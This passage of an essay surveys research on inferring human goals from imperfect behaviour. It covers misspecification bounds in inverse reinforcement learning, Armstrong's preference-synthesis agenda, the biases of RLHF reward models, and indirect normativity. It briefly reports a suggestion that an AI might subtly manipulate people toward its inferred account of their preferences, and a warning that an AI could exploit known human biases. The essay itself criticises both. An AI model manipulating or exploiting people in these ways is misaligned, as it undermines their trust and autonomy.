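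The available data make long plans harder to detect. Internet companies have short records of many people, and their longer records cover only what people do online. Those records may show someone reading course notes for months, but not the exam or the job that followed it.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator who finally does the task on the last of nine days. By then, a model that assumes noisy rationality has come to assign a high probability to her not caring about the task. Once she does it, the model explains her whole record as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

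### A bound on the damage

These cases don't show how much harm a nearly correct model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) represents a person's goal as a list of numbers $\theta$. The person's true goal is $\theta^*$, and their true behaviour follows $\pi^*$. The observer has a model $\tilde\pi$ of how people with each goal behave, and picks the $\tilde\theta$ that makes the observed actions most probable under that model.

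Hong and colleagues measure model error by the relative entropy between $\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)$ and $\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)$. Both policies are conditioned on the same goal, so this error differs from the error in predicting behaviour. A model that reverses the signs of both the planner and the goal predicts every action correctly, but it is badly wrong about what someone with the goal $\theta^*$ would do.

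Hong and colleagues' worst-case theorem concerns environments with a continuous range of actions. For any observed data and any assumed model, the true human policy can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead the observer to a squared error of more than half the maximum. They also require each observed action to be the person's most likely one, so the result doesn't depend on unlucky data.

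They illustrate it with a choice of a number between 0 and 1, where $\theta$ determines which numbers earn the most. Suppose someone picks 0.95, and an observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. But suppose also that people whose $\theta$ is close to 0 are a billion times more likely than that model predicts to pick a number in an interval a trillionth wide around 0.95. They still do so less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is almost right about them. However, someone who did pick a number in that interval probably has a $\theta$ close to 0, in which case the observer has made nearly the largest possible error.

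Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the odd attraction has to sit exactly where the data are. They prove that the expected error stays bounded if both policies are *strongly log-concave* in $\theta$. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c>0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

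where the average on the right runs over the situations the person actually encounters. The bound applies to the squared error, so a model with a hundredth of the divergence guarantees a tenth of the error in $\theta$.

The condition roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises, it can't become more attractive again as $\theta$ rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues nevertheless found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. The condition excludes the indifferent planner, because its actions don't depend on the goal and $c$ would have to be zero. But it allows a reversed planner, because reversing the sign of $\theta$ leaves the curvature unchanged. The bound still holds for a reversed model, but the divergence on its right-hand side is large,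 and nobody can measure it without knowing what the person wants.

### Testing the bound

Hong and colleagues also derived bounds on the divergence for particular biases. If a person discounts the future by a factor $\gamma^*$ and the model assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it comes to 500, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful.

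The experiments were more encouraging than this number. In three small grids, the observer had to infer how valuable a distant goal was compared with a nearer stopping point. The simulated person either discounted too heavily or underestimated the chance of moving in the wrong direction. In both cases, small divergences were associated with small errors in the inferred value. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the observer had to infer where the pad was.

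Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumes they are experts will therefore tend to infer the wrong location for the pad. The researchers mixed the imitation policy with a near-optimal one to make increasingly accurate human models, and the error in the inferred location fell as the models improved.

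This is good evidence that modest errors in a human model need not be disastrous, but each experiment had only one unknown number. The researchers also knew where the pad was, so they could separate the players' goal from their clumsiness and build models that got steadily closer to the truth. Someone modelling career choices doesn't know people's goals in advance, so a change that improves predictions may make the model of human error worse.

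### Mistakes that noisy rationality tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which mistakes an observer can make and still infer the right reward function. They assumed unlimited data and counted a reward function as right if it has the same optimal policies as the true one.

An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no mistakes at all. An observer who assumes noisy rationality tolerates a wide range of them. As long as the person sometimes takes every action, the inference succeeds exactly when

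$$\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid s)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

in every state, so that the person's most frequent actions are the best ones. The frequencies of the other actions don't matter.

This gives a precise boundary between slips and systematic errors. If the commuter wants speed and takes the motorway on 60 per cent of mornings, the observer infers the right road even if her lapses follow no known formula. But the observer gets it wrong if habit puts her on the river road most mornings. The smoker who wants to quit also errs systematically, so the observer gets that case wrong too.

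The tolerance largely disappears if the AI has to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best one. A noisy rationality model then still gives the right ranking if its reliability parameter is wrong, but not if anything else about it is wrong. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on 70 per cent of mornings, the river road on 20 and a bypass on 10, but would be better off on the bypass than on the river road. The observer correctly recommends the motorway, but when the motorway closes, it recommends the river road because she takes it more often than the bypass.

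### Slightly wrong assumptions

Requiring exactly the right ranking is strict, since a nearly correct one might be good enough. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a later paper by Skalse and Abate (2024), therefore measures how far apart two reward functions are. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate object to the distance Hong and colleagues used, because multiplying a reward function and its negative by a tiny number makes them arbitrarily close, even though they still reward opposite behaviour.

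By the new measure, noisy rationality isn't robust to even the smallest change in the observed policy. Suppose the motorway is better for the commuter by 0.002 and her reliability is 1. She then takes it on 50.05 per cent of mornings, and would take it on 49.95 per cent if it were worse by 0.002. An error of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to reverse the inference about which road is better for her. This does little harm if she barely cares which road she takes. But people also choose almost at random when they care a great deal and can't work out the answer, as with the digit of pi.

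More surprisingly, the theorem about discounting shows that if the observer's discount factor differs from the person's at all, the inferred reward function can be at least as far from the true one as an unrelated function would be. For example, the commuter passes a café every day and doesn't care whether she stops there. Her discount factor is 0.9 per step, but the observer thinks it is 0.91. A reward function that gives her 910 for entering the café and −1,000 for leaving one step later fits her behaviour under the observer's model, because $910-0.91\times 1{,}000=0$. With her real discount factor, the same function makes each visit worth $910-900=10$, so an AI that planned for her with that factor would keep sending her in. Multiplying both rewards by a thousand makes a visit worth 10,000, which could outweigh everything else she wants.

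Small errors in an observer's probabilities can have the same effect. A bet that pays 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails has an expected value of 0 at even odds, but 20 if heads has a probability of 0.51. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who is slightly wrong about the probabilities in the environment has no useful guarantee either. Both theorems apply to optimal and noisily rational planners. They matter in practice because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so an observer will almost certainly use a slightly wrong value.

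### The role of the permitted goals

Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the discount factor does limited damage, while Skalse and Abate show that it can do unlimited damage. Much of the difference comes from which goals they allow. In the landing game, every possible goal is a location for the pad, and no location corresponds to gaining 910 for entering a café and losing 1,000 for leaving. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including contrived ones, and a single bad case rules out a guarantee.

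Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and describe how to soften it. Suppose the true reward function belongs to some set of likely ones with 95 per cent probability, and the algorithm chooses from that set whenever it can. If the assumed planner tolerates the mistake within that set, the inferred reward function will be close to the true one at least 95 per cent of the time. A simplicity prior could supply such a set. The rewards of 910 and −1,000 take extra bits to describe but explain the commuter's behaviour no better than a reward of zero for the café, so the prior would favour zero.

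A prior on utility functions can therefore protect against some errors in the planner, which is an argument for putting a prior on both. It protects less when real goals are structured like the contrived ones. Getting a dog, for example, brings years of pleasure and then grief when it dies. Suppose the pleasure is worth 58 on the day the owner gets it and the grief will be worth −100 twelve years later. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, getting the dog is worth about 4 overall, but with 0.96 it is worth about −3. A prior that excluded such goals would exclude some that people really have.

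Experiments with more realistic biases fall between the two theories. Chan and colleagues (2021) tried many models of bias from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Skalse and Abate (2024), who cite this work in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model outside very narrow domains, because a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science.

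## Where further assumptions could come from

If an AI cannot tell goals from errors by observing behaviour, it needs normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption is that people choose worse when they are drunk. Because of it, almost anyone who saw a drunk man phone his ex-wife at two in the morning would call it a mistake.

### What agreement between people shows

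The impossibility results apply to human observers as much as to machines. Yet people routinely judge one another's goals and errors, and their judgements often match. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation.

The first part of this seems right. Suppose two people label twenty of a stranger's choices as sound or mistaken, and agree on eighteen. Tossing coins would produce at least that much agreement only about once in 5,000 tries, so the two probably have something in common, though it could be a shared prejudice. The second part needs a qualification, because children hear explanations such as "he didn't mean it, he's tired" from their parents. They may learn many of their assumptions this way, provided that they trust the explanations, and an AI could be taught the same way.

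Armstrong is fairly optimistic because he thinks designers need only extract the assumptions people already use. *Figuring out what Alice wants* calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A critic replied that extracting these assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, because someone's judgement of the drunk caller also comes from a flawed mind, and the AI needs a model of the judge's errors too. Armstrong conceded that it was no easier, but thought that neither task was insoluble. He also saw an advantage in starting with the assumptions, since an AI could use them to work out anybody's values but couldn't work out other people's values from one person's.

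An observer might not need shared assumptions. A participant in a discussion with Christiano imagined thousands of brilliant people studying a cooperative alien species for generations. The participant argued that they would surely come to understand its values, and that if they could repeat this with other species, it should be possible to formalise their method, like the discovery of physical laws.

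*How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* includes the reverse case, in which an alien studies humans. The alien sees opportunities for profit everywhere and might conclude that people don't want to be rich, because they ignore these opportunities. One reader suggested pointing out an opportunity and seeing whether the person takes it, but admitted that working out what someone has noticed could be intractable. The person may have seen the opportunity years ago, taken a better one and forgotten the first.

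### Looking inside the algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining how a person reaches a decision, and illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, one of the 990 hands he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. She can call, which makes both players show their cards, or fold and lose the hand.

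*Poker example* sets out what she does in each case:

| | Alice expects to win if she calls | Alice expects to lose if she calls |
|---|---|---|
| She wants money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob | Fold | Call |

Alice's call rules out two of the four combinations but doesn't reveal her goal, though her program might. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. The first program looks like that of someone who wants money, and the second like that of someone who wants to lose.

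In ordinary life, we would judge whether Alice wants Bob or money by watching how she responds to his flirting or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong answers that this relies on assumptions about how people in love behave. An agent could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly as a money-lover would, though it wouldn't seem human to us. The impossibility results concern policies, and two programs with the same policy can work differently internally, so reading the program provides information that behaviour does not.

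*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* describes a program that mixes two estimates of Alice's chance of winning, with weight $a$ on the one based on the cards and $1-a$ on the one based on Bob's manner. Suppose the estimate is 0.999 from the cards and 0.2 from Bob's confidence. If Alice wants money, she calls only if $a$ is above about 0.38. If she folds, an observer who knows the odds might think she wants to lose, but someone who can read $a$ may find that she distrusts the odds instead.

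This works only if the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean. For example, the goal of the program that calls when a number $x$, calculated from Bob's manner, is below a half depends on what $x$ represents. Alice is trying to lose if $x$ is the probability that she wins, and trying to win if it is the probability that Bob wins. The code is the same in both cases, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

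Armstrong proposes interpreting an internal variable by checking which facts about the world it predicts. If $x$ is usually high in hands that Alice goes on to win, it probably represents her chance of winning. This test is sensible, but it assumes that her beliefs are roughly accurate. If she reads people so badly that $x$ is usually low when she wins, we would read $x$ backwards and infer the opposite of her goal. The test therefore still needs a competence assumption, though a weaker one that covers her beliefs rather than her whole plans.

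*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could help, because they partly show how the brain handles particular concepts. Armstrong described the more ambitious uses of neuroscience as "science fiction superpowers" for now. His critic expected most neuroscientists to say that they couldn't do this within ten years, and added that the AI would have to know whose preferences it had found. For example, when the commuter imagines her boss's annoyance at her lateness, her brain contains a small model of her boss, with its own likes and dislikes.

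Looking inside could also reveal desires that never affect behaviour. Suppose a man has always wanted to write a novel but has never written a line. A scan might show that he imagines the finished book and feels good about it. A sceptic has asked why an AI should pursue such desires instead of treating them as pretence, and a scan can't settle the question. Armstrong counts the desire because he chooses to define preferences by what people mark as better or worse in their mental models, which he acknowledges is a normative assumption.

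### People's judgements about themselves

Armstrong developed this definition into a research agenda. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions. Its basic unit is the *partial preference*, a person's mental comparison of two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor.

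The AI first collects partial preferences, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that barely disturb the person's state of mind. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person has never considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up, weighted by strength. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these raise or lower the weights of their other preferences.

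Suppose the commuter's wish for speed has a weight of 5 and her wish for the view a weight of 4, and she also wishes she cared less about saving minutes. If this last wish lowers the weight of speed by 2, the AI sends her along the river, but if it lowers it by only 0.5, she goes by motorway. The smoker's wish to quit also counts directly, whereas methods based on noisy rationality or tests of competence tend to treat the habit as a goal. The agenda's main attraction is that it can handle everyday errors, as long as the people who make them regard them as errors.

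Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases, in addition to the effects of culture and question order described earlier. They conclude that an AI can't simply use someone's assessment of their own rationality, because a slightly different history would have produced a different assessment. Short questions reduce the questioner's influence, but they can't remove the influence of the person's past.

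Extending preferences to new situations is even harder. One reader valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. Armstrong replied that this problem was part of the stage of working out what mental symbols mean, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it.

People might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that they would almost inevitably say no if an AI told them what they really preferred. He suggested involving them in constructing the function and perhaps, if it seemed safe, having the AI subtly manipulate them towards it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more. The objection seems right, and the suggestion is hard to reconcile with a method designed so carefully to avoid influencing people with its questions.

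Armstrong estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that this route could lead to a safe AI. *Full toy model for preference learning* later applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and the example suggested that there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

Assumptions could also come from psychologists' judgements about which behaviours are biases. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* proposes taking an ideal planner such as AIXI, giving it every known cognitive bias, and finding the simplest utility function that then explains human behaviour. The essay acknowledges that, as with other hand-written planners, any missing bias would be mistaken for a value. It estimates that trusting the list to be complete would require tens of petabytes of very good evidence, about as much information as a brain contains. That may be too strict, since a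 description of human error could be much shorter than a description of a brain. But psychologists call something a bias because it departs from a standard such as probability theory, so their list already contains a view about how people ought to choose.

A good list would also be dangerous, because an AI can use what it learns about human irrationality to exploit people, as Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. An AI that has learned about anchoring won't mistake its effects on donations for generosity, but a fundraiser could use the same knowledge to get more money out of donors.

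### Evolution and ancestral environments

Some choices that look foolish today may have made sense in the environments where the human brain evolved. Eating as much sugar as possible, for example, is a good rule when sugar is scarce but a bad one when it is plentiful. Armstrong and Mindermann consider basing a prior on planners on this idea. An observer would assume that people's mental shortcuts, like those in resource-rational analysis, were close to the best available in ancestral environments, and would treat the shortcuts' failures in modern environments as errors.

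They object that working out the details appears extremely difficult, and that the method assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they call certainly false. Contraception, for example, defeats the purpose for which sexual desire evolved, so an AI that took reproduction as the goal would classify it as a mistake and might try to help by making it unavailable.

A more modest version would use evolution as evidence only about planners, not about goals. The two are hard to separate because a shortcut can be efficient only relative to some goal. The taste for sugar could be a crude method of getting enough energy, in which case the AI should keep the bakery's customer away from the cakes, or it could be something the customer values for its own sake. Evolution produced both this taste and parents' love for their children as means to reproduction, but most parents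 would be appalled by an AI that therefore treated their love as a crude method of spreading genes.

### Language models trained on human judgements

Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of remarks about what people wanted and where they went wrong. A language model could therefore give an AI easy access to the assumptions people share. In the earlier example, it took about 900 labelled choices to bring the sensible explanation of a person level with a degenerate one. A language model could produce 900 labels in minutes, but a prejudice common in the training text would affect all of them, so they would not amount to 900 independent judgements.

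Many developers also train their models on direct comparisons, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, and a reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices, usually with the formula

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

This is the noisy-rationality model with two options, so it treats a systematic error as a preference. Suppose 70 per cent of raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, although all of them want the truth. The model fits a higher reward to the wrong answer, by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Adding more raters makes this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

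Good results from this training are weak evidence that the model has learned what people value. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers in practice mostly aim to improve performance on specific skills and do not measure how well a model is calibrated to specific values. A model can write excellent code and still have learned the raters' preference for confident answers. To find out whether it has, researchers would need cases where they already know the raters were wrong, which are much harder to find in ethics than in arithmetic.

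### Acting well under several priors

An AI might not have to choose one set of assumptions. Another participant in the discussion with Christiano suggested a more conservative approach, in which designers specify a class of priors and the AI looks for an action that does reasonably well under all of them. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the class, the AI chooses the action $a$ that achieves

$$\max_a\;\min_{\Pi\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_\Pi[u\mid a].$$

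For example, after the commuter's five mornings by the river, the probability that she wanted speed was 0.32 if one commuter in five acts out of habit, and 0.54 if one in two does. Suppose the right road is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, and that telling her the travel times and letting her choose is worth 0.2 under both priors.

| Action | One in five on habit | One in two on habit | Worst case |
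|---|---|---|---|
| Send her by motorway | −0.36 | 0.08 | −0.36 |
| Send her by the river | 0.36 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell her the times | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The priors give different answers about the road, but each implies that she should hear the times. The approach works best in cases like this, and such agreement may explain why asking and informing seem so reasonable when someone's goals are unclear. A reader of Christiano's post similarly suggested that an AI default to increasing a person's agency whenever it can't tell what they prefer.

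However, adding a prior to the class can lower this guarantee but never raise it. Suppose designers add one under which the commuter reacts to facts so badly that telling her the times is worth −0.1. Tossing a coin is then the best of the four actions. If the class admits every possible reward function, the half-maximal regret result applies, and no policy can guarantee much. The designers therefore have to exclude the absurd priors while keeping the true one. That still requires normative assumptions, but weaker ones, because they don't have to say which of the remaining priors is right.

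This kind of caution can also mean giving up benefits. Under the first prior, sending the commuter by the river is worth 0.36, which is 0.16 more than telling her the times. That loss hardly matters for a decision about her drive. In medicine, an AI that rejected every treatment that was harmful under some prior in its class might end up treating nobody.

### Defining value by deliberation

Christiano himself prefers to stop looking for a utility function behind behaviour. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) instead specifies a goal through a hypothetical process. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values through a procedure for finding them out, rather than listing them directly. *Indirect decision theory* gives the basic idea, which is to define the utility of a world as how good a person would judge it to be after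 an idealised process of reflection.

In Christiano's version, a simulated person thinks for a very long time in a virtual environment and then writes down a utility function. The AI can estimate what the person would write and act on its best guess without running the simulation, just as a mathematician can bet on a conjecture before anyone proves it. If the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the commuter would favour the motorway after considering everything, it can send her that way without deciding whether habit or the view explains her past drives.

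This replaces the problem of separating goals from errors with a prediction problem, on which an AI can get some feedback. It can predict what people will conclude after a day's thought, then check a day later. But nobody can check a prediction about a thousand years of thought, and someone who thinks for that long may drift into strange views. The choice of environment, including what the person reads and whom they talk to, is therefore also a normative assumption. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

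The participant who imagined the alien species argued that inferring the utility function properly would give the same answer, without anyone having to design an environment. Suppose the aliens hold red cubes sacred and blue eggs abhorrent, and disagree about blue cubes. If they would all decide that blue cubes are sacred given enough time, a good model of them as bounded reasoners already implies this. The model treats their present disagreement as uncertainty about a question they haven't finished working out, and gives more weight to conclusions they reach after long thought.

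The participant first made this claim about bounded reasoners to answer an objection from Christiano, who had raised the committee example described earlier. Christiano objected that treating the committee as if it had already reached an efficient compromise avoids the difficulty. Christiano had also listed simple ways people might have no fixed utility function to recover. For example, their preferences may change over time, depend on which options are available, or develop differently depending on the order in which they think about things.

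If the aliens would call blue cubes sacred whether they considered colour or shape first, both methods can reach the same answer, and the choice between them is mainly practical. But if those who start with colour end up abhorring blue cubes and those who start with shape end up revering them, a model of how the aliens think implies two answers. Which one we get then depends on the choice of environment in Christiano's method, and on the weights given to planners in the joint prior.

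*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and questions whether a utility function can represent human values, because some of them may be incommensurable. Suppose the commuter can't choose between a job near her parents and a more interesting one far away. If the two had equal utility, an extra £100 a year for either would decide it, but she would probably still be torn. A joint prior can keep the utility function by attributing her indecision to the planner, so that she has a ranking but hasn't worked it out. If the values are incommensurable, there is no ranking, and an AI that confidently picked a job for her would be making up the answer.
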